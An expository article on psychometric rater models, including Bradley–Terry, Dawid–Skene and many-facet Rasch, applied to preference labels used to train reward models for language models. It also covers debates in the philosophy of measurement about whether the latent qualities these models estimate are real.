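# Psychometric rater and item models for preference annotation data

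## What do preference labels record, and why model the rater?

Psychometric rater models are statistical models for data in which several raters judge several things. They separate each judgement into the quality of the thing judged, the rater's habits and the difficulty of the task. Statisticians and psychologists developed them for examinations and medical records, and researchers now apply them to preference annotation, the work of judging what language models produce. Here, a *response* is the output being judged, usually text from a language model, and a *rater* is the person or other language model that judges it.

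Most preference data take one of two forms. The simpler is a rating, a score for a single response. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings from a 2020 OpenAI study in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The coherence rubric defines a 1 as a summary that is impossible to understand, a 4 as one with mistakes or confusing phrasing, and a 7 as one that is perfectly clear. It doesn't define a 5 or a 6, so raters have to judge for themselves how far a slightly clumsy summary falls below "perfectly clear", and two careful raters can give it different scores.

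The other form is a comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, which may have been due to the correct name, the caveat or the length.

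Some datasets also record how strong the preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which raters chose a value from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify it.

### From labels to a reward model

Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The choices train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has one output. They then adjust the network until the responses that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. In the next stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model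 scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This also trains the language model to produce responses that match any rater habits the reward model has learned.

The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

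Here $r_i$ is the latent quality of response $i$, an unobserved number that the model uses to explain the response's wins. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

The difference in $r$ between two responses is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters prefer response $i$ three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The logistic function converts log-odds back to a probability. A difference of 1 therefore means odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and a probability of 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. If a reward model assigned 1.4 to the Ramaphosa answer and 0.4 to the Zuma answer, it would predict that 73 per cent of raters choose Ramaphosa. Rewards of 11.4 and 10.4 would give the same prediction because, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons identify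 only differences in reward.

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When two responses' scores differ by 1, each vote for the lower-scoring response narrows the gap about 2.7 times as much as a vote for the higher-scoring one widens it. The gap therefore stays at 1 when 73 per cent of the votes are for the higher-scoring response.

### The missing rater

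The formula contains $r_i$ and $r_j$ but no term for the rater, so a vote from the most careful rater in the pool changes the estimates as much as a vote from someone who did not read the answers.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions under which this is harmless. The first is that every response has a fixed value for its prompt. (Realists about latent variables think this value exists apart from the votes, while operationalists think the score means no more than the procedure that produced it.) The second is that each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the larger sum. The third is that the difference between a rater's two biases is a random draw from a standard logistic distribution, for every prompt and every pair of responses. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from these assumptions,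 and raters' biases appear in it only as random noise.

The last assumption matters most. A standard logistic distribution is centred on zero, so using it assumes that raters have no shared bias. If most of them favour longer answers, that bias does not average out, and the fit includes it in $r$, where it looks like quality. The distribution also has the same width for everyone, which assumes that all raters are equally erratic.

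Inattentive raters can make the preference between two responses look weaker than it is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual reading of a label as one random draw from the opinions of a whole population, and adds a probability that the rater gives the comparison full attention. A rater who does not chooses either response with equal probability. Suppose that 90 per cent of attentive people prefer response $i$, so that the true log-odds are 2.20. If raters are attentive four times out of five, the observed share falls to 82 per cent and the log-odds to 1.52, which shrinks the estimated gap between the two responses by almost a third.

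On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell good work from bad with tolerable error, even under assumptions generous to the expert. This is because most comparisons in those datasets are close calls, on which a careful rater's votes look much like coin tosses.

### How far raters agree

This matters because raters often disagree, as recent data show. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports and had three experts judge each one. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. Since tossing coins would produce 50 per cent agreement, researchers often quote kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. Here kappa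 is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.428. Lv, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, reports nearly the same result. Experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time.

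Wang and colleagues report a far higher figure for HelpSteer3-Preference, a kappa of 0.890, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. But they calculated it after filtering the data. From the three to five judgements on each comparison, they kept the three that agreed best, and they discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. They attribute the high agreement to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The figure measures agreement in the filtered data, which is useful to people choosing a dataset, but it is a poor guide to how often people disagree about responses.

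Agreement is no better for ratings. For the 371 summaries in the OpenAI data with scores from at least two raters, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas between 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy. They attribute the low values partly to skew, since most raters gave many 7s. When data are skewed, kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree. For example, two raters who agree on 90 per cent of a yes/no task get a kappa slightly below zero if 95 per cent of each rater's labels are "yes". The claim that more than 20 per cent of preference labels are noise still circulates, but it comes from papers from around 2023 and is now of historical interest.

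Agreement of 71.4 per cent between pairs of raters fits at least three different situations. Raters might share the same view of every comparison but record the wrong choice about 17 per cent of the time. They might agree perfectly on about 43 per cent of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest. Or they might make no mistakes and find no comparison hard, but 83 per cent have one taste and 17 per cent have the opposite taste. The share of unanimous trios is also the same in all three situations, about 57 per cent (Lv and colleagues report 57.8), because with three votes between two options it follows arithmetically from pairwise agreement. The first situation calls for better raters and the second for different comparisons. In the third, a single reward model will misrepresent some raters whatever the developer does.

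The case for modeling raters is older than language-model preference data. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter objected that agreement measures do not show which of two disagreeing raters is more accurate. Agreement can also come from error, since two raters who are both wrong on every yes/no question agree perfectly. To estimate how accurate each rater is, an analyst has to keep the record of who judged what and model the raters individually.

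### Severity, discrimination and difficulty

*Severity* is how far a rater's scores fall below other raters' scores for responses of the same quality. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. This gap reflects severity if the annotators scored works of comparable quality. If the lower-scoring annotators were given weaker works, part of the gap is accurate scoring, and we cannot tell how much from the raw averages.

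*Discrimination* is how strongly a rater's judgements follow real differences in quality. It is easily confused with mildness, but a milder rater can discriminate less well. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven language models mark student projects that human teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower than the assistants on average, yet its marks had the highest correlation with theirs, 0.74. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked only 6 points lower but had the lowest correlation, 0.46. Adding 41 points to every Opus mark would remove the average gap without changing its ordering of the projects, but adding a constant to Haiku's marks would not improve their correlation with the assistants' marks. In a separate test, Alexander planted errors in copies of a finished project. One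 copy presented randomly generated numbers as downloaded data. Six of the graders gave that copy 0, while Haiku gave it 100, the same mark it gave the original and every other copy.

The assistants are also raters. Based on these marks alone, we could equally call them lenient or call Opus severe, because severity is always relative to other raters.

*Difficulty* has two senses. For a *criterion*, one dimension on which raters score a response, it means how hard it is to score highly. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer five yes/no questions about search results. They define a question's difficulty as the point on the quality scale at which a search result has an even chance of a "yes". "Is its topic clearly related?" had a difficulty of −2.57, and a question about thorough treatment had a difficulty of 4.12. Under their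 fitted model, a search result at zero on the scale gets a "yes" to the first question about 95 per cent of the time and to the second about 5 per cent. For a comparison, difficulty means how hard it is to judge correctly. The two kinds of difficulty can easily differ, since two essays may score highly on every criterion and still be very hard to choose between.

The data cannot always separate these three quantities. In HelpSteer3-Preference, judgements cluster near −2 and +2 on the general, science and coding prompts, but near zero on the multilingual prompts. Different vendors supplied the raters for the two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the general, science and coding prompts may train its raters to give firmer verdicts, and also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Neither vendor's raters judged the other group's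 prompts, so the data are consistent with both explanations.

### Three origins and one awkward word

The models that attempt the separation come from medicine, educational testing and judged examinations. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where clinicians make mistakes and the true answer is unknown. Item response theory began in educational testing. A teaching module from NCME (2025), the National Council on Measurement in Education, traces it to Frederic Lord's doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952, and to later work by Allan Birnbaum and Georg Rasch. Many-facet Rasch models extended Rasch's version to examinations that need human judges. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, modeled the judge's severity as well as the task's difficulty.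 *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that it is fairer to measure judges' severity and correct for it, because training does not easily change how they perceive a performance.

The word "item" means different things in the three literatures. In the manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, the items of a Dawid–Skene model are patients, whereas an item in a school test is a question.

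| Where the word occurs | What "item" means there | Word used from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene models, as in Passonneau and Carpenter | the thing that raters label | response, or comparison if the label is a choice between two |
| Many-facet Rasch models, as in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | a rating dimension such as coherence | criterion |
| Item response theory with a model as rater, as in Schmidt and colleagues | a yes/no question in a rubric, with documents in the role of the test-takers | criterion |

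The notation also varies between papers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use θ for the quality of a response, while Passonneau and Carpenter use it for a rater's error rates. Below, θ is always the latent quality behind ratings, and $r$ is the latent quality behind comparisons.

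## What would it mean for a latent quality to exist?

Fitting a model gives every response a θ or an $r$, whether or not anything in the responses corresponds to that number. The claim that the number measures a real quality may mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before.

1. *Summary*: the score predicts how this pool of raters would vote. The claim is false if new votes from the same pool keep missing the predicted shares.
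2. *One dimension*: a single ordering of the responses accounts for the judgements of all raters, who may still differ in severity and discrimination. The claim is false if some raters reliably order the responses differently from others, or if preferences run in a circle, so that A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
3. *Common cause*: the responses differ in some one property, and those differences produce the judgements. The claim is false if the shared ordering came about in another way, for example because raters copied each other or because several unrelated properties added up to it.
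4. *Goodness*: that property is quality. The claim is false if it turns out to be something else that raters reward, such as pleasingness, so that a pleasing bad answer beats a good one that is less pleasant to read.

The summary claim can be true when the one-dimension claim is false. If 83 per cent of raters have one taste and 17 per cent the opposite, a score lead of 1.59 for the majority's choice predicts the pool's vote shares exactly, yet no single ordering describes both groups. The scores would not show this split, because a reward model gives each response one number and so puts all responses in one order whatever the raters think. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) similarly criticizes psychologists for presuming that an attribute puts people in a single order because total test scores do.

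A single ordering also does not guarantee a common cause. Raters who all follow a checklist, with two points for accuracy and one each for sources and tone, will produce the same ordering, but it will combine three properties. A common cause may also have little to do with how good the responses are. In the PRISM example, a rater who did not know the name of the South African president could still have preferred the Ramaphosa answer for its caveat. If raters generally prefer answers with caveats, then a real property of the responses produces the judgements, but an answer with a caveat can still be wrong.

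### The argument for realism

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) makes an influential argument that latent variable models presuppose something real. It distinguishes the symbol θ in the equations from the number that an analyst computes from the data, usually a weighted sum of scores. Researchers call both by the same name, and analysts say that the number estimates θ. But they use an IQ test to learn about intelligence, so they need some view of what θ stands for.

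Borsboom and colleagues consider three views of latent variables: realism, operationalism and constructivism. Constructivism holds that a latent variable is a construction of the human mind and need not exist apart from measurement.

Operationalism holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. One objection is that every test would then measure something different. In a test with three questions, a, b and c, questions a and b together would define one latent variable, while b and c would define another. An operationalist therefore cannot state the hypothesis that all three questions measure one thing. Adaptive testing, which gives people different questions but scores them on the same scale, would make no sense either.

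The same difficulty arises for preference data. Different vendors' raters judged different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and a developer who trains one reward model on all of it assumes that both groups' votes measure the same $r$. A strict operationalist would say that each group's votes define a separate quality, and would have no reason to put the two on one scale.

A milder position is that latent variables are useful for prediction or for condensing data. Borsboom and colleagues reply that someone who thinks this has no principled reason to weight the scores as latent variable theory recommends. That reply has less force here, because a developer can choose the weights that best predict votes held back from training. This is a good reason if the developer is making only the summary claim.

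Borsboom and colleagues have two main arguments against constructivism. The first depends on whether the latent variable explains the scores, as in a reflective model, or is made up of them, as in a formative model. Socioeconomic status is formative, because a pay rise increases someone's status but a higher status does not cause the rise. Psychologists nearly always choose reflective models, and Borsboom and colleagues think only realism gives them a reason to, since a variable has to exist before it can explain anything.

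Preference data contain both patterns. When several raters score the same summary for coherence, their scores look like repeated measurements of one thing, so a reflective model is natural. Coherence, accuracy and coverage look more like parts of overall quality than effects of it. Correcting a false date makes a summary better by making it more accurate, so it would be odd to say that the summary's quality explains its accuracy. A realist about the quality behind different raters' scores on one criterion can therefore doubt that a single θ explains the scores on every criterion.

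The second argument is that analysts admit they can be wrong. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, the model still includes a probability that Jane is more intelligent, which makes sense only if there is a fact about which of them is. Bayesian statistics also relies on there being such a fact, because a prior distribution whose probabilities sum to 1 assumes that one of the values is correct.

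A constructivist could try to replace "the model is true" with "the model fits the observations". Borsboom and colleagues object that a model with one latent variable and a model with two can fit the same observations equally well. If truth means only fit, assuming either model is the same as assuming the other. An analyst would then be estimating the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. They concede that this need not trouble a determined constructivist. They say they have shown that realism is the natural reading of these procedures, and they leave it to constructivists to supply another.

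The argument from error is weaker than it seems for preference data, because a score based on 20 votes can be wrong about the share of votes that the whole pool would give, and that share is a fact about the raters. A developer can therefore be mistaken about something without assuming that any single property of the responses explains the votes. The argument from pooling is harder to answer, because anyone who puts different raters' judgements on one scale is relying on more than a summary of one group's votes.

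### Differences between people and differences between texts

Realists also have to explain how the latent variable is related to the scores. Borsboom and colleagues propose a limited causal relation, in which differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores. They do not accept the further claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers.

A cause has to vary with its effect, and in data from many people tested once, each person's position on the latent variable is constant. On their analysis, saying that Einstein would have scored lower with less intelligence only restates the fact that less intelligent people score lower. The model also contains no account of how anyone arrives at an answer. For example, general intelligence is not among the steps Einstein might take to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He might try some rules, notice that each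 number is the sum of the previous two, remember Fibonacci and write 13.

A model that describes the differences between people well may describe few of them individually. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which a model with one or two latent variables fitted the differences very well, although most of the simulated people individually had some other structure. Nobody has shown that a change in one person's intelligence has the same effect as a difference in intelligence between two people. Borsboom and colleagues contrast this with height, where the effects are the same. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person.

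In preference data, responses take the place of the people, and raters take the place of the test questions. Response quality is more like height than like intelligence. A response also has a fixed position, but anyone can edit the text, and new raters can judge the edited version without having seen the original. Improving a response differs little from replacing it with a better one, since a text has no inner life to preserve. The limit that Borsboom and colleagues place on causal claims therefore matters much less here. It is also less of a problem for developers than for psychologists, because reinforcement learning changes which responses a language model produces. For that purpose, knowing why some responses do better than others is almost enough, but the new responses may differ from each other in ways that the rated ones did not.

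An edit may still raise the score by changing a different property from the one that distinguished the original responses. If those responses differed mainly in accuracy, adding three paragraphs to one of them may win votes through length, and the rise in $r$ will look the same as one caused by greater accuracy.

Whether a latent quality exists is partly a question about the rater, because the steps between reading a response and voting on it take place in the rater's head. Two raters can reach the same vote differently, one by checking the facts and the other by liking the tone, and a scale that fits the pooled votes may describe neither of them. Preference data have an advantage over most psychological tests here, because a rater judges many responses. With enough labels, an analyst can fit a model to that rater alone and compare it with the pooled model.

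Borsboom (2015) points out in *What is causal about individual differences?* that a person's latent position is relative to a population. On a normally distributed scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 means only that 84 per cent of people score lower. John's score can drop from 1 to 0 because he has changed or because everyone else has improved. Reward scores are also relative if a developer sets the average response at 0. Adding enough strong responses to raise the average by 1 would then lower an unchanged response's score from 1 to 0. The differences between scores, and so the predicted votes, would stay the same. A causal claim about reward is therefore safer as a claim about differences.

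### The true score

Classical test theory, the framework that most psychologists learn first, does without a latent cause. It divides an observed score into a true score and an error, and defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score over repeated measurements:

$$t_i = E(X_i), \qquad X_i = t_i + E_i$$

Here $X_i$ is person $i$'s observed score, $t_i$ is the true score and $E_i$ is the error, which averages zero by construction. The word "true" is misleading because the definition does not mention intelligence or anything else the test is supposed to measure, so every procedure, even a nonsensical one, has a true score.

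The repetitions are also imaginary. People remember their answers and get tired, so Lord and Novick's standard textbook borrows a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown for his opinion of the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, concludes that the true score is best thought of as a fiction. Nobody could carry out the repetitions, and it is unclear what should vary between them, because the error would have no source if nothing varied, and Mr Brown could become a different person if everything were allowed to vary.

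For responses, most of this difficulty disappears. Earlier ratings don't change a text, so a researcher can repeat the measurement by drawing another rater from the pool. A language model that judges the same text in a new conversation each time comes close to Mr Brown's situation. The expected score is then an ordinary average over the pool, and more votes give a better estimate of it. Borsboom traces the idea to Edgeworth, who in 1888 proposed to treat "the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgment". That describes the summary claim very well, except for the word "competent", because researchers who use preference datasets largely have to assume that the raters are competent.

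This true score is real, but it is not a latent cause. Borsboom shows the difference with a diagnostic test for Alzheimer's disease. If having the disease is coded as 1 and the test detects 80 per cent of patients who have it, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.80, which is the expected test result, but a disease status of 1.

Votes work in the same way. Suppose that two answers are identical except that one cites a real court case and the other an invented one. Raters who can tell the difference choose the accurate answer, and the rest choose at random. If 30 per cent cannot tell, the accurate answer wins 85 per cent of the votes, a lead of 1.73 in $r$. If the developer hires better raters and only 10 per cent cannot tell, the accurate answer wins 95 per cent and its lead grows to 2.94, although neither answer has changed.

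The reward score can be interpreted as a true score or as a latent cause. If it is a true score, $r_i - r_j$ is the log-odds of the pool's vote. Both 1.73 and 2.94 are then correct, each for its own pool, and it makes no sense to ask which is the real lead. If it is a latent cause, the difference in accuracy stayed the same while the raters' discrimination rose, and a model with no term for the rater has mixed that discrimination into the responses' scores. A whole pool can also be wrong under this interpretation. If the invented case fooled every rater, the responses would still differ in accuracy, but a true score would not reflect that difference.

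Fitting many comparisons at once constrains the model in a way that a single vote share does not. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 88 per cent of the time. If such predictions held, that would be evidence that one dimension is enough to describe the votes. It would not settle whether that dimension is a cause of the votes or an average over the pool of raters, since an average can fit the predictions just as well.

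In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh took a test to be valid if the statement that it measures the attribute is true. They found that "measures" means different things in different theories, and once concluded that neither logic nor evidence forces a choice between them. If intelligence is defined as the true score on an IQ test, every IQ test measures it by definition. In a latent variable model with one dimension, expected scores must rise with the latent variable and depend on nothing else. By that standard, votes that favour the longer of two equally good responses are biased.

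### Validity as existence and causation

Borsboom rejects that conclusion in his dissertation and points to a different account of validity, set out in *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). On this account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement results. Correlations with other variables are not part of the definition. Researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores.

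For preference labels, this definition combines the common-cause and goodness claims. It requires that responses really differ in quality and that those differences change the votes. The definition addresses the right question, but it is a weak requirement for anyone who wants to use the scores. Votes that depend slightly on quality and strongly on length would satisfy it, yet a developer who trained a language model on them would mostly get longer answers. The developer therefore needs to know how much other factors affect the votes, as well as whether quality does.

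### Replies to the realists

Michael Kane replied to Borsboom's 2006 article by defending pluralism. He accepts latent causes as one legitimate reading of scores, but he also accepts operational readings, as long as nobody adds unstated theoretical claims to them. For many years, length was defined operationally by a metal bar in Paris, and this worked well until physicists needed a better definition. Kane's rule is to state each inference that someone wants to draw from a score and then ask for evidence for it.

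Kane also doubts that fitting a model adds much meaning. Without a theory of the attribute, a latent scale gets its content mostly from the tasks used to build it. Saying that some unspecified attribute causes the performances makes little practical difference until someone uses that claim to justify predictions about other tasks.

This is a sensible way to treat reward scores. A developer needs only the summary claim to forecast how the same raters will vote on similar prompts. But training a language model to maximise the score requires that high scores still go with good answers among texts unlike any the raters judged. The developer needs evidence for this whichever philosophy of measurement is correct.

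Klaas Sijtsma, another psychometrician, took the opposite view to the realists. In his view, latent variables only summarise the variation in the data. A good fit may support the hypothesis that, say, inductive reasoning drives the answers to a test, but establishing this also requires human judgement and other kinds of evidence. He sees no problem if a new set of questions yields a slightly different latent variable, because the variable depends on the data. Sijtsma also thinks the realist standard is impractical. Few psychological attributes have a theory detailed enough to explain how they produce answers, so researchers have to use whatever evidence they have, including the correlations that Borsboom would set aside. The same applies to response quality, since nobody has such a theory for it.

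The two camps have since agreed on a practical matter. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) defends adding up the scores on a test. In many widely used item response models, people with higher totals tend to have higher latent values, which justifies ordering people by their totals. For preference data, this helps only when the same raters have scored every response. Otherwise, a response may have a low total just because its raters were severe.

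Empiricists argue that researchers can use these models without being realists about latent qualities. Hood (2013) agrees that a researcher can propose a reflective model as a hypothesis and test it while remaining agnostic about whether the latent quality exists. But Hood thinks testing makes sense only if evidence could in principle justify belief in unobservable things, and that estimating someone's ability commits the researcher to its existence. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, rejects this condition on testing. Peterson holds that accepting a model requires only believing that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees closely enough with the observations.

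Peterson argues that rival models often fit equally well, so if fit justified believing a model, researchers would be justified in believing two models that contradict each other. Peterson's example uses answers from 1,200 people to twelve questions about their needs at work. One model used all twelve questions and another used only six, and both passed the usual tests of fit. The example is weaker than the argument because a realist can believe both models. If the larger model is true of all twelve questions, then a smaller model of the same form is true of any six with two for each need.

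Borsboom and colleagues give a better example. A model with one continuous latent variable implies the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with just two kinds of case. The two models are real rivals, because responses differ in quality by degrees under the first and are simply good or bad under the second. An analyst who looks only at averages and correlations cannot tell which is true, so it would be rash to believe either on that evidence, though both may predict the votes well.

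## How does the Dawid–Skene model infer a true label without an answer key?

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every case belongs to one of a few categories and that each rater tries to name the right one but sometimes makes mistakes. It does not represent differences of degree within a category. These assumptions suited the patient records that Dawid and Skene worked on.

Dawid and Skene's data came from anaesthetists who judged patients' health before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) refitted the model in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They report that five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated each patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once, giving seven ratings per patient.

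Dawid and Skene estimated the patients' true categories and the anaesthetists' error rates together, because taking the most common rating as the truth would give a careless anaesthetist as much influence as a careful one.

### A confusion matrix for each rater

The model's unknowns are the share $\pi_t$ of cases whose true label is $t$, for each label $t$, and a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$ for each rater $j$. The entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$, so a perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

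Pullin and colleagues refitted the model to the anaesthetists' data and estimated frequencies of 0.37, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.07 for the four categories. For a patient who truly belonged to category 1, the anaesthetist with three sets of ratings had an estimated 86 per cent chance of choosing 1, a 10 per cent chance of choosing 2 and a 2 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. With four categories, each anaesthetist's matrix has 12 free entries, so the model has 63 unknowns to estimate from 315 ratings. To steady the estimates, Pullin and colleagues start with a weak assumption that raters are right 60 per cent of the time, which has about as much weight as eight imaginary ratings for each true category.

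The probability of the labels that $J$ raters give to case $i$ is

$$P(y_{i1},\dots,y_{iJ})=\sum_{t}\pi_t\prod_{j=1}^{J}C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

For each possible true label, the formula multiplies the label's frequency by the probability of each rater's choice given that label, then adds up the results. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are unrelated given the true label, an assumption called *conditional independence*. This assumption is doubtful even for the original data, where the model treats one anaesthetist's three ratings of a patient as unrelated. Someone who misinterprets a form once may well misinterpret it the same way a few weeks later.

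### Expectation and maximisation

We could fill in the confusion matrices by counting if we knew the true labels, and we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true label if we knew the matrices. Since we know neither, expectation–maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

The expectation step takes the current matrices and frequencies as correct and works out $\gamma_{it}$, the probability that case $i$ has true label $t$:

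$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s}\pi_s\prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

The maximisation step takes those probabilities as correct and recounts. Each case now counts fractionally towards every label it might have:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k}\gamma_{it}}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}},\qquad \pi_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\gamma_{it}$$

The sums for $C^{(j)}$ cover only the cases that rater $j$ labelled, and $N$ is the number of cases.

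Suppose three raters compare two responses, A and B, which are equally likely to be better. One rater is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are right 60 per cent of the time. The strong rater votes for A and both weak raters vote for B. The strong rater's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each weak rater's vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds for A are therefore 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so the model gives A a probability of 0.8 even though most raters chose B. In the maximisation step, this comparison adds 0.8 of a correct vote to the strong rater's record and 0.2 to each weak rater's.

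The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round can make the observed labels less probable, so Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". The starting guess still matters, because the method can settle on a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. Analysts often start from the majority vote. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, did this with three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays and reached stable estimates after three rounds.

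### How agreement reveals accuracy

The example took the raters' accuracies as given. Without an answer key, they have to come from how often the raters agree. Suppose again that A and B are equally common and that each rater is equally accurate on both. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and they agree on a share $a_{12}$ of the comparisons, a little algebra gives

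$$2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The strong rater will agree with each weak rater 58 per cent of the time, and the weak raters will agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. For these three pairs, the left-hand side is 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. We can then recover the strong rater's accuracy from the agreement rates alone:

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.16\times 0.16}{0.04}=0.64$$

This makes $2p_1-1$ equal to 0.8, so $p_1$, the accuracy, is 0.9. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives the general formula for three raters, which allows for unequal label frequencies and for raters who are better at one label than the other. In that formula too, a rater looks accurate if they agree with the other two more than those two agree with each other.

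The square root could equally be −0.8, which would make the strong rater right 10 per cent of the time and the weak raters 40 per cent. This solution swaps the two labels, so that every true "A" becomes a "B" and vice versa, and it fits the votes equally well. Statisticians call this label swapping. With three possible labels there are six equivalent solutions. Analysts choose between them by assuming that raters are right more often than not, or by starting EM from the majority vote. The votes alone therefore do not determine which response is better; the analyst must also trust the raters. If most raters share a bias, the model will treat the biased answer as the truth.

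### Three raters leave nothing to test

With two labels, each rater has two unknown error rates, one for each true label, and the frequency of the true labels is one more unknown. Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of free frequencies in the data. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, but only seven of the pattern frequencies are free because all eight add up to 1.

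| Raters | Free frequencies in the data | Unknowns in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

One or two raters are too few to identify the error rates. Three are just enough, but the model can then reproduce almost any set of frequencies, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold. With four raters, there are six more free frequencies than parameters, which makes it possible to test the fit.

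The three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs in 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that two of them missed about a quarter of the true cases, while the third missed 36 per cent and raised more false alarms. Walter and Irwig point out that the third radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other. Because the model had to estimate seven unknowns from seven frequencies, the votes could not show which explanation was correct.

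A little shared error can reverse the model's choice of label. In the earlier example, suppose the two weak raters sometimes make the same mistake, so that they agree 56 per cent of the time instead of 52, though each is still 60 per cent accurate. The formula now estimates the strong rater's accuracy at 73 per cent and the weak raters' at 67 per cent. When the strong rater votes for A and the other two vote for B, the model gives A a probability of only 0.39 and chooses B. The true probability of A is 0.81. Chance alone can also move an agreement rate by a few points, since its standard error with 1,000 comparisons is about 1.6 points.

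Pepe and Janes examined 666 real cases classified by three hearing tests, with a reference measurement that showed which cases were truly impaired. The model, fitted without that measurement, estimated the rate of impairment at 54 per cent, when the true rate was 42 per cent. It also greatly overestimated the accuracy of every test. For example, it estimated one test's false-positive rate at 13 per cent instead of 40. Where all three tests were positive, the model gave a 99 per cent probability of impairment, but only 63 per cent of those cases were impaired. The tests tended to make the same errors, and the model counted their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

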